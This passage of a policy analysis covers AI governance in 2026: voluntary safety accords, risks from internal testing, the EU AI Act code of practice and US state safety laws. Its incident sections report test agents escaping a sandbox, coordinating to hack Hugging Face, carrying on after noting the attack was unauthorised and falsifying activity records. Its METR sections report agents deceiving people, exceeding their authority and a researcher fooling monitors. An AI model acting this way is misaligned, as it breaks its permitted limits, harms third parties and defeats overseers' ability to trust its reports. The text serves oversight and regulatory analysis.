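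Critics doubt that companies will police themselves for long without a law. Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks of AI, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has said that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, told the AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Desai welcomes the accord but thinks it leaves a critical gap, because two developers could fulfil it through audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the accord's text supports the criticism.

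Clayton answers that the government must now make sure the commitments lead to action, and the December meeting was some evidence that it is trying. A better argument for starting voluntarily is that audits need experienced auditors, and passing a law does not produce them. Illinois has already passed a law requiring safety audits, and audit firms that practise on willing companies now will do the required audits better later. The accord also improves on the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme, which required no outside check.

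These benefits depend on someone outside the companies learning what the auditors find. If every report stays with a board committee, other auditors can't learn from it, and legislators can't tell a good audit from a superficial one. The accord could then delay a law, just as the nuclear industry's offer of backup power weakened the case for a rule on hydrogen igniters. Congress will probably hear early in 2027 that all six companies have hired auditors. Until it also hears what those auditors examined and found, it should give the accord little weight in deciding whether a law is necessary.

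## Use and testing of models inside the company

Under the September accord, six companies promised to hire auditors, who will have to examine work that customers never see. A developer's staff use its newest models before the public does, usually with fewer restrictions. Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that models they were testing had got into outside organisations' computer systems. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the developers.

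### Why risk begins before release

An agent that writes code inside a company may also be able to start training runs and direct other AI systems. For this it needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems, so its mistakes can spread well beyond its task. Kwon and Casper point out that some employees can also rewrite an internal model's standing instructions, so one careless or hostile person could make it do harmful work.

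Models now do much of the work of building their successors. Infobae, citing Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The 26 percent figure is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside developers, warns that a misaligned model doing AI research could pass its faults on to later models, especially as fewer people check its work.

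An unreleased model is a tempting target for thieves. A developer can keep it on computers with no internet connection, limit who may use it, install hardware that makes the weights hard to copy, and vet suppliers. These precautions cost money and slow the staff down. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages them, since the first company to use a powerful model for its own research gains an advantage that grows over time.

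### Rules written around release

Product safety law is usually written for products that a company finishes, checks and then sells. But engineers may start by trying a model on small jobs and gradually come to depend on it, so there may be no particular day when they deployed it. They may also adapt one tested model into several versions, each with different tools. In these cases, a rule that requires a check before release doesn't establish when the check is due.

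According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each partly cover internal use. The Senate bill they examined would in practice not cover it.

Kwon and Casper describe two ways a law could cover models used inside the company. It could apply once a model does important work, can reach sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria closely match the risk, but officials would depend on the company to report when a model met them. Alternatively, the law could apply once the company had used a set amount of computing to run the model. That is easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

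How a law defines internal use matters because the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as operational use, whereas Charnock and colleagues also count testing as internal use. A law limited to models that a company relies on for its business might not cover a hacking test, but a law that included models with reduced safeguards would.

### The attack on Hugging Face

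OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure what the models could do. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access.

Agents running mainly on an unreleased research model found previously unknown flaws in a service connected to the sandbox and used them to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Agents that should have worked separately shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's version of the timeline.

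| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity brings down an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes hacking tests |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
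| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this within a day of making the connection. By then, about eight weeks had passed since one of its teams first saw signs of trouble, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what that team had seen. An incident-reporting deadline would not have shortened those eight weeks, because a company cannot report an incident its managers have not noticed.

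OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack came from those 198. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they continued because public documents led them to think that the test also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

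Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as blaming faulty reward functions in a task that OpenAI had told the models to do. Much of the evidence fits her description, but it leaves out that some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. An inspector could have noticed the impossible tasks, leaky sandbox and missing monitors without settling this argument.

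OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from this incident. It now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

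Fortune reported that OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra, its next model, until it had stronger security. OpenAI chose all these measures itself and can relax them. Researchers told Axios that better security controls would not be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

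On 30 July Anthropic began to disclose incidents of its own. Claude models taking hacking tests had reached the production systems of three organisations because someone had misconfigured the test environments and left them connected to the internet. Charnock and colleagues record that nobody noticed at first. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. It had told the models they were in a simulation, and its assessment that month found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

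In August it emerged that a similar mistake had let one of Meta's models into another company's systems. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported. KQED had warned in July that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, did not prove that they had had no incidents.

On 28 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had also compromised accounts on other platforms, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, Mission Local reported. By November, California's attorney general was referring to 80 known incidents.

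### Whether anyone had to be told

Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is less clear which authorities the other three developers told.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

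Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain than Snow. They analyse the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share, although only California's law was in force that summer. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control or monitoring, and counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

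OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, so the exclusion for tests arguably does not apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. It now seems more likely that they did, because METR found in August that agents had falsified parts of their activity records. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

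Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether it must report the incident, even though officials are supposed to learn from the report that there is something to investigate. They propose requiring brief reports for a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that hurt nobody. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

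California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a company hacked by an AI agent may have to tell the public about the attack while the agent's developer does not.

General law may still apply after the event. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the test environment was flawed and lacked proper oversight. OpenAI's admission that some early signals should have triggered a faster response will help Bonta. OpenAI can answer that it had tested the sandbox and that the flaws had been unknown.

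OpenAI publicly replied that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That objection may be fair, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring monitoring and secure test environments. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The order would matter far more because it would make safeguards for internal testing binding on OpenAI, though not on its competitors.

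### METR's assessment of four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, an outside organization, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

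Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential information about how staff used AI and how they monitored it. METR combined this with benchmarks, reports of past misbehaviour and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

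On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, it says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

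The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

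Overall, METR judged that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months, and the July attack suggests it was right to worry. The attack also shows how quickly such an assessment goes out of date. METR published on 19 May, two months after it stopped collecting evidence and a week after the first OpenAI agent left its message. The model behind most of the attack came from training runs in May and June.

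Participation was voluntary throughout. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without the public knowing. It could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it needs good relations with developers, so it seldom contested redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it also left out unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions.

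The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, and saw a draft only a week before its planned publication. The findings are therefore more credible than a company's account of itself. But readers cannot use the report to tell which of the four companies was safest, or treat the absence of a criticism as a good sign.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt work on its premises for six days. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems. The three took no payment from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

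The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. The transcripts were missing an estimated 10 percent of the activity of the agents under investigation, and the investigators could not question the model involved. They delegated much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

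Their report therefore explains what the agents did much better than why OpenAI took so long to notice. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the report but told Mission Local that it hardly covered OpenAI's organisational failures. A regulator would probably have examined those failures first.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests experiments that remove part of the training data to test whether that part caused the behaviour.

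### Placing evaluators inside companies

Charnock and colleagues propose making this kind of access routine through embedded assessments. Independent evaluators would work in a developer's offices with roughly the same access as its risk staff or senior alignment researchers. They would use the live systems, interview employees and read internal records. The paper recommends starting with three subjects.

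| Subject | What evaluators would check |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | How much activity the monitors cover, whether they recognise harmful acts, and how quickly someone reviews an alert |
| Security controls and permissions | Whether sandboxes hold, and whether agents have more access than their tasks need |
| Alignment | Whether training rewards cheating or deception, and whether current methods will still work on stronger models |

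OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of traffic went unmonitored, but that unmonitored traffic included the hacking tests. An evaluator who could ask for a list of everything the monitors did not cover would have had a good chance of noticing this. An evaluator who also talked regularly to research staff might have heard about the message board in May.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if that person did not resolve them. As the practice matures, the worst unresolved cases would go to a government body.

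These assessments would rest on a contract between the developer and the evaluator, so in practice the developer would choose the evaluator. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors answer to the state instead. Under the paper's safeguards, evaluators would keep editorial control, declare conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer and accept no payment that depends on the result. These conditions address financial pressure better than the pressure to keep access. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, yet its risk report shows that the wish to be invited back can make an evaluator gentler. An independent board committee could choose the evaluator instead, as happens with auditors, or a government institute could.

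People who share an office for months may also become reluctant to criticise one another. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings, and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined. However, rotation means that new evaluators have to learn the company's systems from scratch, and a long wait will put off some of the few people with the right skills.

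The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei offered ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic before its November report were a large improvement on the six days at OpenAI.

Evaluators with this access could also check whether developers keep any promise to slow down. On 4 September the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with third parties verifying compliance. They said AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

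### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have reason to worry that an evaluator working alongside their staff may overhear a research plan or learn how engineers solve a problem, since redaction cannot remove that knowledge afterwards. Charnock and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements, limits on what evaluators can open or take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They point out that a developer's own employees may be free to move directly to a rival, so an evaluator bound by such terms could pose less of a risk. This is a good answer for individual evaluators, but it works less well for an evaluation organisation that serves several rivals, unless it assigns separate staff to each.

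Letting outside evaluators work in the developer's building has security benefits as well as risks. Evaluators who test a model remotely need credentials that work over the internet, which a thief could steal. On site, they can use the developer's own computers instead. But they would also see exactly how the company contains its agents, which an attacker would want to know, and their tests of live monitors could set off false alarms. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of embedded assessment that covered security controls, so that part of the plan is the least proven.

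Cost is a weaker objection for developers than for evaluators. The $400,000 spent on AI analysis of the Hugging Face attack is small compared with the research delays that OpenAI blames on the incident. Finding enough experts is harder. American nuclear plants each have at least two resident inspectors, and matching that minimum at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI would take only ten people. But one METR researcher needed three weeks to test part of Anthropic's monitoring, and the full proposal covers far more. Experts who moved into developers' offices would also have less time to test models before release.

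The legal risk is harder to remove. Evaluators may find that a monitor failed after the company publicly vouched for it, and a court can order the evaluators to hand over their records. A federal court, for example, made Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI, which is already defending itself against Bonta, has a reason to limit what outsiders write down. Charnock and colleagues answer that assessments are meant to find such problems, so developers will largely have to accept the risk. They acknowledge that, while assessments remain voluntary, a developer can avoid the risk entirely by refusing them.

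## The European code of practice, a voluntary text backed by law

Developers can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but they must still obey the law behind it. That law, the AI Act, has placed binding duties on the developers of the most capable models since 2 August 2025. Independent experts finished the code three weeks earlier to give companies one way to show that they meet those duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the rules through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break them.

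### What the Act requires

The strictest of the Act's rules for models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that figure. Article 55 then gives it four duties:

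1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough, who should do it or how much risk is too much.

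The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The package did not postpone the duties on models or the start of fines. Under the original Act, models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

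The AI Office can demand information, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and tell it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. If, during talks about a systemic risk, a developer offers to take certain safety measures, the Act also lets the Commission make that offer binding.

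### From framework to incident report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk. The drafters cite the part of the Act that each commitment rests on, and warn that following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act.

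A developer must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model in training will pass the threshold. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Like earlier safety frameworks, the framework sets out risk tiers and the protections each requires. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached. Such a forecast could give officials time to prepare, and neither the White House pledges nor the Seoul commitments included one.

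During training, staff run quick, mostly automated tests at points the company chose in advance, such as after a set amount of computing. Before release, they do a full assessment in which they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add protections and repeat the assessment. The code names some risks that every signatory must consider, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control.

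The company still sets its own tiers and decides whether it has stayed within them, as under the Seoul commitments, but the code makes the framework harder to change. Each revision needs a log of what changed and why, and the result must be "at least state-of-the-art". The AI Office could therefore question a change such as Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, whereas the Seoul commitments left such changes to the company. At least once a year after release, the company must also review whether it has followed its framework and record any failures. The clause on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but does not mention this review, so officials may have to ask for it.

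Outside evaluators also have to test the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what signatories must give them, including access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside testing if the model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. The first exception makes sense for minor upgrades, though the company itself judges whether the models are comparable. The second could become common, because several developers compete for the same few evaluators.

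The developer must then send the AI Office a model report before release, describing the risks it found and what it did about them. It does not need the office's approval to release the model.

The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The law firm BCLP gives two of these deadlines in *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. BCLP attributes them to the Act, but Article 55 does not specify a number of days.

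| Step | What the Act requires | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks | A written framework with risk tiers, at least two weeks before release |
| Risk assessment | State-of-the-art evaluation | Quick tests during training and a full assessment before release |
| Outside evaluation | No explicit requirement | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
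| Model report | Technical documents, available to the AI Office on request | A safety report to the AI Office before release |
| Incident report | Reporting "without undue delay" | Deadlines that depend on the type of harm |

OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. A Commission official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had reported their incidents before making them public. The code also partly addresses OpenAI's earlier failure to act on signs of trouble, because a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its framework immediately. The forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in May was arguably a near miss, but this provision would have helped only if someone had recognised it as one.

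### OpenAI, xAI and Meta

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is listed. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had still not signed at the end of July 2026.

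| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and security | None |
| How it shows that it manages systemic risk | By following the code | By following the code | By another adequate method |
| How it shows that it meets the transparency and copyright duties | By following the code | By another adequate method | By another adequate method |
| Largest possible fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same | The same |

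Signing therefore changes how a company proves compliance, but the Act's requirements stay the same. The AI Office can check whether OpenAI did what the code describes. Meta has to explain its own method and persuade the office that it works, which probably means more paperwork and less certainty about the result. But Meta can choose a cheaper or better method.

The Commission promised signatories more trust and a lighter administrative burden. Its July 2025 guidelines warned that other companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials would know less about what they were doing. There is little public evidence that this has happened. The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in August 2026, but it chose them because they had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. Some of them may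 also have refused the code. The Commission has not named them, so outsiders cannot compare how it treats signatories and non-signatories.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, are the companies known to face the closest questioning on safety. Meta's models also got into another company's systems during a test, but there are no reports of formal proceedings against Meta over it. Incidents seem to have attracted more scrutiny than refusing to sign. The Commission has also investigated X, the social network linked to xAI, over sexualised images from the Grok tool. But it opened that case in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so the case is not evidence about xAI's partial signature.

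### The complaint that the code goes beyond the law

When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach.

The European Commission replies that the code is voluntary. A company that does not want to take the code's extra steps can "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The drafters would add that every commitment is based on a provision of the Act.

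Kaplan is right that the code contains steps the Act does not. Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, a forecast of future risk tiers or a report within five days. The Act's preamble mentions independent testing, but only "as appropriate" and as an alternative to internal testing. A commitment can have a legal basis because it serves a duty in the Act, even if the duty does not require that particular step.

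The Commission's reply is sound only if other methods have a real chance of being accepted, and there are some reasons to doubt that they do. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's and explain any gaps, which makes the code the yardstick even for companies that rejected it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the AI Office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, non-signatories can choose little beyond their method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also called the safety chapter a minimum standard of practice.

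However, officials who must judge whether a company has "adequately" reduced a risk need something to compare the company's measures with. Without the code, they would have had to invent a standard case by case, which would have left Meta with more legal uncertainty. Meta's complaint would be much stronger if the AI Office rejected a method that worked just as well as the code's, but the office has not publicly ruled on any alternative.

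### The AI Office's first four months

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff talk with a company about the company's safety practices. It still regards these as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. This is close to the strategy Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

The office soon escalated to formal requests. Mätzler dates the first to 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, the weekend when the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced them. One set dealt with safety and security, and the other with copyright and training data. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq notes that a model developer can face a large fine for ignoring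 such a request or giving a misleading answer.

Virkkunen said in October that the safety requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and so sent both companies formal requests.

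The Commission followed up in November by asking the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

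Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no proceedings under the model rules and no fines. It had not published the companies' answers or the results of any model evaluation of its own.

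Four months is fast for a European investigation, but OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between the Hugging Face attack and the arrival of those replies. The Commission has five years to impose a fine for a violation. Under draft rules from October, each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A fine in 2030 might deter other companies, but it would do nothing about the models now in use.

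The AI Office also has limited ability to check what companies tell it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported this year that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has brought in outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts appointed in June, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The office is also building secure environments where its staff can test models themselves, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

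Testing a model would not have uncovered everything that went wrong in July, such as OpenAI's failure to pass early warnings to its managers. To find such faults, officials would need to see the company's records or visit its offices. They can demand the records. Mondaq reports that they can also inspect premises and interview people in cases about AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but it lists no such powers for cases about the models themselves.

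### Whether the Act covers a failed test

OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the law does not apply to the summer's incidents, which took place during tests. Article 2 of the Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Several lawyers made this point in October.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking disagree, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 55 partly supports them, because it refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A developer could hardly assess development risks if the duty began only at release. The exclusion also gives less protection to a company that was testing a model already on the market.

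Under the Act, the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", defined as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission could argue that the agents were tested in such conditions because they entered the systems of real companies, but an agent that escapes from a simulation by accident does not fit that definition well.

The code is clearer, because its signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, so they can hardly say that they never expected to control risks during testing. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act or obstructing its enforcement, not for breaking the code. If the EU's courts decided that the Act excludes internal tests, the companies' promises about those tests would be as unenforceable as the White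 House pledges.

### Whether the legal duty makes the code work better

The number of signatures is weak evidence that it does. Most of the relevant developers signed the code, but leading developers also signed the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, which had no law behind them. Meta signed the 2023 pledges, and Mark Zuckerberg signed the September 2026 accord, yet the company refused to sign the European code. Companies may be more reluctant to sign a detailed text when a regulator can use it to judge them. If so, legal backing makes each signature worth more but may mean that fewer companies sign.

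It is too early to tell whether companies behave more safely. The attack on Hugging Face happened at a company that had signed the whole code and had been under the Act's duties for almost a year, so the code and the Act together did not prevent it. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone in July. Even if such incidents became rarer after August, European law would be only one possible reason, because OpenAI and Anthropic also face lawsuits, California's safety law and pressure from the White House.

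The better evidence is that officials could demand more information when the two companies' voluntary documents fell short, and could threaten a fine for false answers. Britain's AISI had no such power when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Act might not have secured access to that model either, because its duties apply only if a developer places a model on the EU market.

Much of the information still comes from the companies, though. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that campaign on AI policy, wrote to EU leaders saying that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The American nuclear inspections of 2011 support their case.

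If OpenAI left the code, the law would still require it to assess its models, report serious incidents and answer the AI Office's questions. The Commission would then have to judge OpenAI's own method of complying, as it must with Meta's. It would also have to be willing to act on its findings, but Bloomberg notes that formal cases could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

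## State laws and federal bills that turn promises into duties

California, New York and Illinois based their laws on the safety frameworks that companies were already writing, whereas the EU wrote legal duties first and then a code to help companies meet them. Each state requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and its attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would copy this method, strengthen it or add government tests.

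### How the state laws work

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it guards unreleased model weights, and how it manages risk from using its models internally. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

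The law requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but lets it choose that approach. For example, a developer could write that it tests each model for one afternoon, and the law would then require it to do so.

The developer must also publish a report with each new model that summarises the assessments it made under its framework and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

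The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's wording. Illinois used the same template for SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same | The same revenue threshold and closely matching definitions |
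| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus audit results |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| External audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
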